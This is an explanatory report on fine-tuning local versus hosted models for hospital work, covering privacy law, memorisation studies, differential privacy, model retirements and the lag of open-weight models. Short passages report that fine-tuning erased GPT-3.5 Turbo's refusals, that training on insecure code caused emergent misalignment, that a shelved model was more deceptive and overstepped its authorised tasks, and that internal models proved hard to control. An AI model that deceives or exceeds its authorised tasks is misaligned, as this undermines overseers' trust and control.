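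Health-data agreements can cover fine-tuning on a provider's servers. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists fine-tuning jobs among the functions that customers may use with patient data, even where OpenAI stores the data. OpenAI requires the customer to have a signed business associate agreement and an account with either zero retention or modified abuse monitoring. Zero retention doesn't cover training files or other uploads. A hospital that prefers Google or Amazon should get written confirmation that its agreement covers the training job and the tuned model as well as ordinary requests.

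An OpenAI policy quoted in the forum thread *Is the data I upload for fine-tuning used by OpenAI?* reserves a tuned model for the customer that made it, but the customer can't download the model. OpenAI and Google keep the weights, and an adapter for Gemini would be useless without the Gemini base model.

Customers can avoid this by fine-tuning an open-weight model on a rented service. *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (AWS, 2026) describes one such service, which supports gpt-oss-120b and several Qwen and Llama models and doesn't require the customer to manage any machines. An adapter trained this way can run wherever the base model runs, if the service lets the customer download it. The customer still has to send the training data to Amazon.

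### Local fine-tuning compared with hosted models

With local training, the hospital keeps the examples, the base model and the adapter. The rank-16 adapter for Qwen3-32B takes up about 270 MB at 16 bits, so a hospital could store one for each department and load whichever it needs. But the hospital has to find a GPU, someone who can run the training and doctors willing to check examples.

Mansuri and colleagues tested whether a fine-tuned open-weight model can match a hosted one on a narrow clinical task. At Emory University in Atlanta, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's open-weight Gemma-3-12B read reports of head CT scans and label any bleeding inside the skull as acute, subacute, chronic or mixed. They fine-tuned Gemma with LoRA on 4-bit weights.

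Their training data consisted of real reports labelled by GPT-4o, a method called distillation, and reports that GPT-4o invented using real ones as models. They also tried two forms of output, in which the model either wrote its answer as text or passed its result to a small added classifier. Three senior radiologists labelled the 100 test reports. The score is macro-F1, which accounts for both missed findings and false alarms and is averaged over the four labels. A perfect score is 1.

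| Model | Macro-F1 | Reports with all labels right | False alarms in 19 reports without bleeding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.850 | 86 | 0 |
| Gemma, 2,000 real reports, written answer | 0.845 | 85 | 0 |
| Gemma, 2,000 real reports, classifier | 0.792 | 75 | 4 |
| Gemma, not fine-tuned | 0.667 | 66 | 1 |
| Gemma, 2,000 invented reports, written answer | 0.645 | 58 | 2 |
| Gemma, 2,000 invented reports, classifier | 0.635 | 54 | 8 |

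The best local model got one fewer report right than GPT-4o. The result is encouraging, but the sample was small and came from one institution, with only five subacute and six chronic cases. When the researchers used a separate validation set to choose the amount of training data, the best model's score was 0.812. GPT-4o is also an old model, which OpenAI will retire in January.

Training Gemma on the invented reports instead of patient data left it slightly worse than before, though the researchers point out that other ways of generating the reports might work better. Their successful method still sent data off site, since they used GPT-4o to label the real reports after removing identifiers. A hospital that copies the method needs to be able to share that data, and should check whether the vendor's terms allow it to train another model on the output.

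The paper estimates a one-time cost of about $6 and concludes that local labelling pays for itself at roughly 900 reports a year. This assumes that the $8,000 GPU is kept busy with other work for 4,000 hours a year. If the hospital bought the card only for this task, depreciation over three years would cost about $2,670 a year. At GPT-4o's price of 0.24 cents per report, the break-even point would then be about 1.1 million reports a year, before electricity and wages. The $6 also excludes the radiologists' time.

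A local model can also outperform the hosted model used to train it. *Distilling Large Language Models for Efficient Clinical Information Extraction* (Vedula et al., 2025) used more than 3,300 clinical notes from five public datasets. The researchers fine-tuned BioBERT, a language model roughly a thousand times smaller than today's large ones, to find diseases and drugs in the notes. As its teachers, they used hosted models from OpenAI and Google, combined with medical word lists.

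| Task | Hosted teacher, F1 | BioBERT trained on the teacher's labels | BioBERT trained on human labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diseases | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Drugs | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

For symptoms, the distilled model scored 0.68 and the teacher 0.73. Human labels gave the largest gains, so paying doctors to label data may be more useful than buying a larger GPU. Both studies concern extraction, where each answer is short and easy to check, so they provide little evidence about whether a fine-tuned local model could write a good summary of a whole patient file.

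### How much training text leaks out

Training a model on-site doesn't make it anonymous, because a fine-tuned model can reproduce pieces of its training text. Anyone who receives the adapter or can prompt the model may be able to extract those pieces.

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured memorization using real records from the Yale New Haven Health System. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 10,000 inpatient records to suggest diagnoses. Its first suggestion was right for 54.8% of test patients, up from 48.6% before fine-tuning. They deliberately left identifiers in the records to see how many the model would reproduce.

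When the model was given the beginning of each training record to continue, its 10,000 replies contained 3,192 pieces of identifying information that matched the records. These were 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Not all the names were patients'; the paper's example is a doctor's signature. US law also doesn't treat some of the dates and ages as identifiers.

The model reproduced more text when the opening passage was longer. The table gives the share of replies that repeated at least 30 consecutive tokens from the record.

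| Tokens of the record given to the model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 100 | 0.08% | 3.89% |
| 200 | 0.69% | 17.26% |
| 500 | 7.24% | 28.17% |

The figures before fine-tuning serve as a baseline because the model had presumably never seen these records. Medical notes are full of stock phrases, some of which a model can guess or copy from the passage it was given. An attacker needs part of a record to begin with, so the attack is hard for a stranger but realistic for an employee who is allowed to see only some of a patient's file.

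Stopping training early helps only a little. In a related model, memorisation had risen sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, but diagnoses kept improving until the seventh, so the most accurate version had already memorised a good deal. By the tenth pass, accuracy had fallen and the share of repeated passages had grown from 7.53% to 11.61%.

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found much less leakage with a stricter test. At the Technical University of Munich, they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 26,306 German discharge summaries. The patients' names appeared only in the text the model read, not in the answers it was trained to produce. They then gave the model the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether it produced that name.

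The fine-tuned model got one name right, the same number as before fine-tuning. When given the first letter of the name, it gave 91 correct answers, up from 25 before fine-tuning, but these covered only 15 different names both times. On a smaller set of pathology reports, the model produced no correct names. The counts for discharge summaries varied widely between training runs, so a single reassuring test is weak evidence.

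*Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models were more likely to reproduce text that appeared often in the training data, and removing duplicates substantially reduced extraction. But Szep and colleagues found only a weak link for names, with frequency explaining less than 24% of the variation. A hospital should still remove duplicate files, since this takes little effort, but it can't assume that a name is safe because it occurs only once.

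### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. Take two sets of training data, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one record. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

When ε is small, the result would be almost equally likely without the record, so nobody can learn much about that record from the model. At ε = 0.1, including the record makes any result at most about 11% more likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ. At ε = 6, it can make a result up to about 400 times more likely. That is a weak formal guarantee, though real attacks usually extract far less than the limit permits. The training software provides the guarantee by capping each record's influence on every adjustment to the model and adding random noise.

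Szep and colleagues measured the cost at ε = 6 and δ = 0.00001, with the same small Llama model on three tasks:

| Task | Training data | Measure | Not fine-tuned | Ordinary fine-tuning | With differential privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting financial texts | About 30,000 artificial texts | Accuracy | 0.121 | 0.872 | 0.748 |
| Extracting data from pathology reports | 2,553 reports | F1 | 0.289 | 0.862 | 0.551 |
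| Writing follow-up plans | 26,306 discharge summaries | Similarity to the doctor's text | 0.523 | 0.715 | 0.699 |

Performance on the follow-up plans fell only slightly, but the pathology task lost more than half of its gain from fine-tuning. A small dataset is one likely reason, because each report then has more influence and the noise hides more of what the reports have in common. A hospital with a few thousand examples should expect a loss closer to the pathology result.

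The benefit also varied. On the discharge summaries, the model's output contained far fewer names from the training data, but on the financial texts, the number of correctly extracted names fell by only 1%, from 3,601 to 3,563. The untuned model had already produced 3,402 of them, so most could probably be guessed from the surrounding text, which differential privacy can't prevent.

The guarantee also applies to one document at a time. If a patient has five discharge summaries in the training data, the guarantee for that patient can be as weak as ε = 30. Grouping the data by patient gives stronger protection but requires more noise.

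For larger models, another method worked better in the Munich tests. After fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model on pairs of texts, one with names and one with the names masked, to prefer the masked version. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama, this cut correct answers to the first-letter attack from 48 to 3, while differential privacy left them at 50. The quality score fell from 0.739 to 0.701. The method has no mathematical guarantee, though, and a different attack might still recover the names.

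### When data and models count as anonymous

Removing identifiers before training is the most direct protection. HIPAA accepts two ways of doing it:

- **Safe Harbor.** The hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most addresses, dates more exact than a year, and ages over 89. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.
- **Expert Determination.** A qualified expert concludes that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, and documents the methods and results.

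After either procedure, the data is no longer protected health information under HIPAA, so the hospital can train on it much more freely. Automatic tools speed up the work but miss some identifying details. Li and colleagues hand-checked 200 model replies chosen for their overlap with the original records, and found 30 identifying details that their detection tool had missed. Of these, 23 were the patient's gender, which isn't among HIPAA's 18 identifiers, so the tool missed at most seven that HIPAA lists.

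The other 98 sensitive details they found, which included drug use, family relationships and unusual treatments, are a harder problem. A hospital can remove every item on the Safe Harbor list and still leave a combination of details from which a neighbour would recognise the patient. Expert Determination deals with this risk more directly, but it costs more.

European law sets a stricter test and applies it to the model as well. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, even though it stores numbers rather than text. Such a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through prompts, on purpose or by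 accident. The assessment must consider all the means someone might reasonably use, and the organisation needs documents to support its conclusion.

A model that behaved like Yale's would be very unlikely to pass. A European hospital should therefore treat a model fine-tuned on identifiable records as personal data, with the same access controls as the records and a plan for patients' erasure requests. Replacing names with codes isn't enough by itself, because the GDPR still treats coded data as personal if someone can link it back to the patient.

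### Duties under the EU AI Act and weakened safeguards

Fine-tuning could in principle make a hospital the legal provider of a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold for fine-tuning at one third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the hospital can't find out that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². A higher threshold applies to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

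Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. Mansuri and colleagues trained their best model on 2,000 reports of about 850 tokens each, passing through them three times, for a total of 5.1 million tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run needed about 3.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 1/90,000 of the threshold. The hospital may still have other duties under the Act if it uses the model for a high-risk purpose, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first.

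Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that ten harmful examples and less than 20 cents' worth of hosted training could make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful request. Harmless training data also weakened its refusals, though much less. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reported that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code.

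Those are older models, and training on patient summaries is much less likely to cause such a change than training on harmful answers. But the hospital can't rely on the developer's safety tests after it has altered the weights. It should repeat its own tests after every training run, with questions both inside and outside the task. For example, a model trained only on reports that contain a finding may start to report that finding when it is absent. In the Emory study, the training reports all described bleeding, and one version of Gemma then reported bleeding in 8 of 19 scans that had none.

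## Updates, version changes and retirements of hosted models

A hospital that trains its own model decides when to replace it, but the vendor of a hosted model sets much of that timetable. The vendor releases new versions every few months, and these are easy to adopt. It also retires old versions, and each retirement forces customers to test a replacement.

### What an upgrade brings

A customer's program specifies a model by name in every request. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, a customer using Fable 5.1 could switch by changing that name to "claude-fable-5-2", without buying or installing anything.

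| | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price per million tokens, input / output | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |
| The 20-step agent run, with caching | $1.23 | $0.99 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 32.4% | 49.1% |
| AutomationBench (business tasks) | 31.4% | 51.4% |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 17.9% | 41.3% |

The scores come from Anthropic, which chose the tests. Anthropic also says the new model generates output up to 30% faster than the old one. At 30% faster, a reply that took the old model 200 seconds to generate would take about 154.

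The best settings can change when the model does. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's technical report showing that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per FrontierCode task at its "high" effort setting and $44.70 at "max". The model scored lower at "max" than at the setting just below it. A customer who always picks the top setting could pay several times more than necessary after an upgrade.

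Customers moving from older models may have to change more than one line of code. Many programs set a "temperature", which controls how random the choice of each token is. Developers often set it to zero to get nearly the same answer every time. Anthropic removed this setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and requests that include it return an error. Google has also dropped the setting from its newer models.

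Vendors also add features around the models. OpenAI released healthcare versions of four models on 24 November, according to its *Changelog*. These versions use a separate index of medical sources when they search the web. A hospital with a local model would have to build a similar index itself.

### Names that move and names that stay

Some model names always point to a recent version. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to ChatGPT's current model, and OpenAI moved it to a new one on 24 November. For production use, OpenAI recommends its GPT-6.2 models instead. Google moved "gemini-flash-latest" to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. A program that used this name changed models twice in four months without anyone editing it. The bill also rises if the new model costs more or reasons at greater length.

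A snapshot has a fixed name, often with a date, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". The vendor promises to keep that version unchanged until retiring it. A snapshot is the safer choice for a hospital that has tested its summaries on one version, but it has an end date.

The notice that customers get varies a lot:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google's Gemini API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice before retirement | At least 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | At least 60 days | Recent cases range from the same day to 15 weeks |
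| Requests after the last day | Fail | Fail | Fail, or go to a newer model |

OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page sets a minimum of 60 days' notice. In an earlier version of the page, from autumn 2024, Anthropic promised at least six months, subject to a footnote. It gave 61 days' notice to users of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The next table shows how long some models lasted. Each model's start date is the one in its snapshot name or, for Google's models, the release date. The replacement dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

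| Model | Start | End | Life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months |
| GPT-4o, first of two remaining snapshots | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 17 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
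| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 weeks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 9 weeks |

The 2024 models in the table were available for more than two years, while those from 2025 were available for 12 to 17 months. Anthropic promises to keep Fable 5.2 available until at least 9 November 2027, a year after its release. Customers can't use a model for the whole time it is available, because they must test it before adopting it. A hospital that adopted Sonnet 4.5 six months after its release could use it for eight months before having to switch models again.

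When any of the three Google models in the table reaches its end date, Google sends requests for it to a newer model instead of rejecting them. Google has used Gemini 3.8 Flash to answer requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash since 8 October and requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro since 1 December. From 15 December, it will use Gemini 4 Carbon to answer requests for Argon. Carbon has the same price per token as Argon but may reason longer, so replies can cost more and take longer.

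Sending requests to another model usually keeps the customer's service running, and for a shopping site that is probably better than an error. A hospital may prefer the error, because staff notice failed requests within minutes and can write summaries by hand. If the requests are redirected, a version that nobody at the hospital has tested processes patients' files, and its summaries may look normal.

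### Dates that depend on where the customer buys

A model can have different end dates on different services. Claude 3 Haiku stopped working on Anthropic's API in April 2026 but stayed on Amazon Bedrock until September. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that offers models from several vendors, removed GPT-4.1 on 1 June, seven months before the model's last day on OpenAI's API. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave users 25 days' notice. An organisation that buys software containing a model should therefore ask the software company for its end dates as well as checking the model developer's.

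A hosted model can also become unavailable before its published retirement date. Google had listed 16 October 2026 as the earliest retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In July, users in the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date* reported that their requests had started failing with a message that the model was no longer available. One wrote that their application was completely offline. According to another thread, *Gemini 2.5 flash suddenly return 404*, the model soon worked again for some users, but new projects still got an error.

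In September, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users but said they were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. About six weeks later, on 2 November, it gave customers 29 days' notice that it would retire 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash.

### What a forced change costs

OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. This test costs little in machine time but much more in people's time, as an estimate for the hospital shows. The estimate assumes that doctors compare the old and new summaries of 200 patient files, and that both models are priced the same as Sonnet 5.5.

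| Step | Assumption | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarise 200 files with both models | 2.1 cents per summary | $8 |
| Doctors compare the summaries | 5 minutes per file at $150 an hour | $2,500 |
| An engineer adapts the code and prompts | 2 days at $100 an hour | $1,600 |
| **Total** | | **$4,108** |

The estimate of two days of an engineer's time is based on Priyanshu (2026), a developer who described moving between two versions of Gemini. He estimates one day for a small team, or two if the model calls other software in complicated ways.

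The hospital's 3,000 summaries a month cost $756 a year, so one forced change, at $4,108, costs more than five years of use. Customers with large bills will hardly notice that expense, but for a small customer, how long a snapshot stays available can matter more than its price per token.

Even this test would miss rare mistakes. If doctors check *n* summaries and find no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (with 95% confidence). For 200 summaries, that is 1.5%, or 45 patients a month at this hospital. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require checking 3,000 summaries, at a cost of $37,500 in doctors' time.

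Priyanshu's other safeguard is to send 5% of live requests to the new model for 48 hours while watching for slow replies, failed tool calls and higher costs. This works well for a busy website, but the hospital handles only about 100 files a day, so 5% over two days is ten files. The hospital would need to run the trial for weeks or send a much larger share to the new model.

Developers can also need to rewrite their prompts, because a prompt adjusted to suit one model may get different results from the next. Willison (2025) quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who wrote that some prompts will inevitably get worse results, especially those tuned to an older model's quirks. In the thread *Please don't discontinue Gemini 2.5 Flash*, a user reported that Gemini 3 Flash did worse on the user's own tests even after changes to the prompts. The thread isn't evidence of how common the problem is, because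 people who are happy with a new model have little reason to post there.

Customers with fine-tuned models lose more, because when OpenAI retires a base model, the models tuned on it stop working too. Once OpenAI closes self-serve fine-tuning in January, these customers will have to get the same behaviour from a prompt or move their training data to another service.

In regulated uses, a new model can require new approval. A tool that only summarises files may fall outside the rules for medical devices, but one that suggests diagnoses is much more likely to be covered. In the United States, the manufacturer of an AI-based device can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for certain future changes in advance. Without such a plan, replacing the model may require a new application. The FDA aims to decide the most common type, called a 510(k), within 90 days, not counting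 time spent waiting for the applicant. This is longer than Anthropic's 60 days' notice and doesn't include the time the manufacturer needs to test the new model.

Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the EU AI Act will similarly require a new assessment after any substantial change that the provider didn't plan for in the original one. A manufacturer that uses a hosted model should therefore negotiate a longer guarantee of availability before it applies for approval. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its shutdown date, but doesn't publish a price alongside its shutdown schedule.

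### The retirement of GPT-4o

The best-known retirement came on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT without notice. Old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 model. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) collects users' reactions. Many missed GPT-4o's style more than its abilities, and one wrote that the change had affected their ability to work and create in their usual way.

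OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the next day to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it again, and Altman wrote that if OpenAI ever retired the model, "we will give plenty of notice".

OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice when it announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models had more of the warmth users had liked, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates the model's popularity. If OpenAI counted everyone on ChatGPT, most of them were on the free plan, where GPT-4o had not returned.

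Business customers could use GPT-4o a little longer, until 3 April, in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task, according to OpenAI. The API was unaffected at first, and its GPT-4o snapshots will run until 14 January 2027, eleven months after the model left ordinary ChatGPT. A hospital that built its summaries on the API therefore had much more time to switch models than one whose doctors used the chat window.

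OpenAI announced the API shutdown on 14 October, only three months ahead, although its policy is to give six months' notice for generally available models. The schedule lists no safety or compliance reason for the shorter period. GPT-5 users got the full six months.

Anthropic has gone further, committing to preserve the weights of retired models for the long term, and it hopes to make past models available again one day. Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026, is still available to all paying users of its chat service and on request through the API. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for every model. Its commitments also mention a support page it has published for people who have to change models. None of this gives a business the right to keep using a particular snapshot, and preserved weights don't help customers who can't run them.

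### Changes without an announcement

Many users suspect that vendors also change models without telling them. The best-known study of this is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first edition, GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of a set of prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

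The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the test contained only prime numbers. When they tried numbers that weren't prime, the March version called nearly all of them prime too, while the June version called nearly everything composite. Both versions were guessing, and the change in their usual guess looked like a collapse in ability because every number in the original test was prime. The apparent decline in programming also came from the way the researchers tested it, since the June version put formatting marks around its code and the test counted them as part of the program.

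Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to the test and measured a smaller drop, from 84% to 51%. The reply is right that the first figures didn't show a loss of ability, but a change in a model's behavior can still break a customer's software. If the hospital's record system expects plain text and the model starts adding formatting marks, the summaries may fail to load, however good they are. The study compared dated snapshots, so its results show what can change between versions, but they don't show that OpenAI secretly altered a snapshot.

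There is better evidence that a service can get worse while the model's name stays the same. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic in September 2025, describes faults that had lowered the quality of Claude's answers since August. One sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, affecting under 1% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another made the model insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Anthropic denied lowering quality because of high demand, but admitted that its tests had missed what users were noticing. Even when a snapshot keeps the weights fixed, the vendor can change the software and chips that run them.

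Reports from 2026 are weaker evidence. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash latency increase after June 15*, several users describe slower replies from a model Google was about to replace. *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Became Dramatically Worse* accuses Google of degrading an old model to push customers to a more expensive one. Without the same test from before and after the suspected change, nobody can tell whether the model changed, the user's requests changed, or the user had just started noticing mistakes.

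A customer can collect that evidence cheaply. For example, summarising the same 100 invented patient files with Sonnet 5.5 every week costs $2.10 each time, or about $109 a year. Software can check each summary for required facts, such as the drug doses.

Small changes in the score are weak evidence that the model has changed. If a model gets 90 of 100 summaries right on average and the results are independent, the difference between two weekly scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100), or about 4 percentage points. Only a fall of 8 points or more would then be strong evidence of a real change. Reusing the same files usually reduces the noise somewhat, and repeating the test on the same day shows how much remains.

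### Restricted and withheld models

Some of the strongest models are not available to everyone. Claude Mythos 5.2 costs the same per token as Fable 5.2, but organisations have to apply for it and show that they work in cybersecurity or the life sciences. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes a similar scheme, Daybreak, which has two levels of access for approved security teams. OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber in November and told users to complete the Daybreak set-up before using it. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected security teams on 28 October, 13 days before its general release.

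Customers who pay for Fable 5.2 sometimes get answers from an older model. When Anthropic's safeguards flag a request, most Claude applications send it to Opus 4.8 if it concerns cybersecurity or Opus 5 if it concerns biology. Customers on the API have to set up this fallback themselves. Questions about a dangerous virus might trigger the biology safeguard, so a hospital laboratory that asks them should include them when it tests the model. Anthropic has reduced the number of false alarms, and laboratories can apply for adjusted safeguards.

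Governments can also order a provider to withdraw a model. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, reports that Anthropic had to withdraw earlier Fable and Mythos models under government directives. Anthropic later restored access to Fable 5. No notice period protects customers in such a case, so a tested backup model is useful here, as it is during an outage.

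Sometimes a vendor doesn't release an expected model. On 28 September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Customers who wanted a successor to GPT-6 Astra had to wait until November for GPT-6.2 Astra.

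Axios reported on 24 November that OpenAI and Anthropic have internal models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that these models have been hard to control in tests. Staff at the companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may slow or hold back its own. A hospital that hopes for steady upgrades from a hosted model should therefore judge it by what the current version can do.

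## Renewing a local model and the capability gap

A hospital that downloads a model's weights can use that exact model for as long as it has a machine to run it on. Nobody can retire or alter the copy on its disk. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts this among the benefits of open weights.

Being able to keep a model unchanged matters most for research and audited uses. The Emory team that compared GPT-4o with Gemma on CT reports can rerun Gemma in 2030, but OpenAI plans to retire the GPT-4o snapshots in January 2027. A manufacturer whose medical tool has regulatory approval can keep the approved model instead of reapplying on a vendor's timetable.

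Identical weights don't guarantee identical text. The order in which a GPU adds numbers can depend on how many requests share a batch, and the resulting rounding differences can change one token and then everything after it. A hospital that needs to reproduce results should therefore archive the exact quantised file it used, along with the tokenizer, serving software and settings. It should also keep a copy of the licence. Apache 2.0 grants permanent rights to users who follow its terms, while some custom licences let the developer end the user's rights if the user breaks a condition.

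The drawback is that the model never improves by itself. A model downloaded in 2026 has no information about a drug approved in 2027 unless retrieval software adds it to the prompt. The model also keeps making the same mistakes until the owner replaces it.

### What a replacement involves

Downloading the new weights is the easy part. The owner also has to go through these steps:

1. **Read the licence**, even if the old model came from the same developer.
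2. **Check the memory** for the weights and for the KV cache at normal load.
3. **Update the serving software.** A new design often needs a new version. When Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December 2026, ready-made software packages for vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, came with it, according to oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026).
4. **Repeat the tests** on the hospital's own files, and keep the old weights in case the new model does worse.
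5. **Retrain the adapters**, which work only with the weights they were trained on. The training examples carry over, but the training run and its tests don't.

For the patient summaries, the doctors' comparison of 200 files would cost $2,500, as it did for a hosted model. Pan's one to three engineering days add $800 to $2,400. The total of $3,300 to $4,900 is close to the $4,108 estimated for a forced change of hosted model. Owning the weights therefore doesn't make a change much cheaper, but it lets the hospital choose the date or skip a release.

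Upgrading a local model can require buying new hardware if the newer model needs more memory. The table compares two model families. The figures for Kimi K2 come from the developer's description, quoted in *A new kind of badgeware license?* (Maffulli, 2025), and those for GLM-5.2 come from *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Size of the weights |
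| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 1,000 GB at 8 bits |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,561 GB as published |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 753 billion | 40 billion | 753 GB at 8 bits |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | About 750 billion | About 40 billion | About 750 GB at 8 bits |

The 16 A100s in the Carnegie Mellon calculation have 1,280 GB of memory, which is enough for K2 at 8 bits per parameter, but K3's weights alone exceed that by 281 GB. A third server with eight more A100s would provide enough memory, at $120,000 for the cards, but vLLM's guide to K3 starts from the newest GPU types, so the older cards might not run it well or at all. Storing K3 at 3 bits per parameter would reduce it to about 1,050 GB but might lower its quality. K3 also has more than three times as many active parameters as K2, so at equal precision a machine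 must read over three times as much memory for each token.

Upgrading was much easier for owners of GLM-5.2. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by training the same base model further, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, so the new version fits on the same hardware. Buyers can't know in advance whether a model's successor will need more memory. Buying spare memory offers some protection, but K3 needs 56% more than K2 did at 8 bits, and few buyers will pay for that much unused capacity.

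### How far open-weight models trail

Even an owner who installs every new open-weight release stays behind the best hosted models. Epoch AI estimated that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight model trailed the best model of any kind by four months on average. The gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11) on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about that far apart. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average gap of three months and about 7 points.

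To get a lag in months, Epoch AI takes each day in the period and finds the best open-weight model available by then. It looks back for the last day on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better, and counts the days in between:

lag = today − last day on which the leading model was not significantly better

The average of these daily figures is the published lag. Between open releases, the lag grows by one day every day.

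The estimated lag depends heavily on what counts as "not significantly better". Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, with 153.5, which suggests a lag of at least five months. But both scores are uncertain by several points. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from resampled benchmark results, and it treats an open-weight model as level with an older leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, a rule that favours the open-weight model. If Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag would be six months.

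A rough check supports the longer figure. Epoch AI found that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point rise takes 8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months.

The lag differs on other tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* contains the cybersecurity and furniture figures, and the two rows on score thresholds come from an independent analysis of 17 benchmarks.

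| What the test measures | Lag in months | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's general index, near-ties counted as level | 4 | January to May 2026 |
| Epoch AI's general index, higher score required | 6 | January to May 2026 |
| Score thresholds on public benchmarks | 4 to 6 | 2026 |
| Score thresholds on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 | 2026 |
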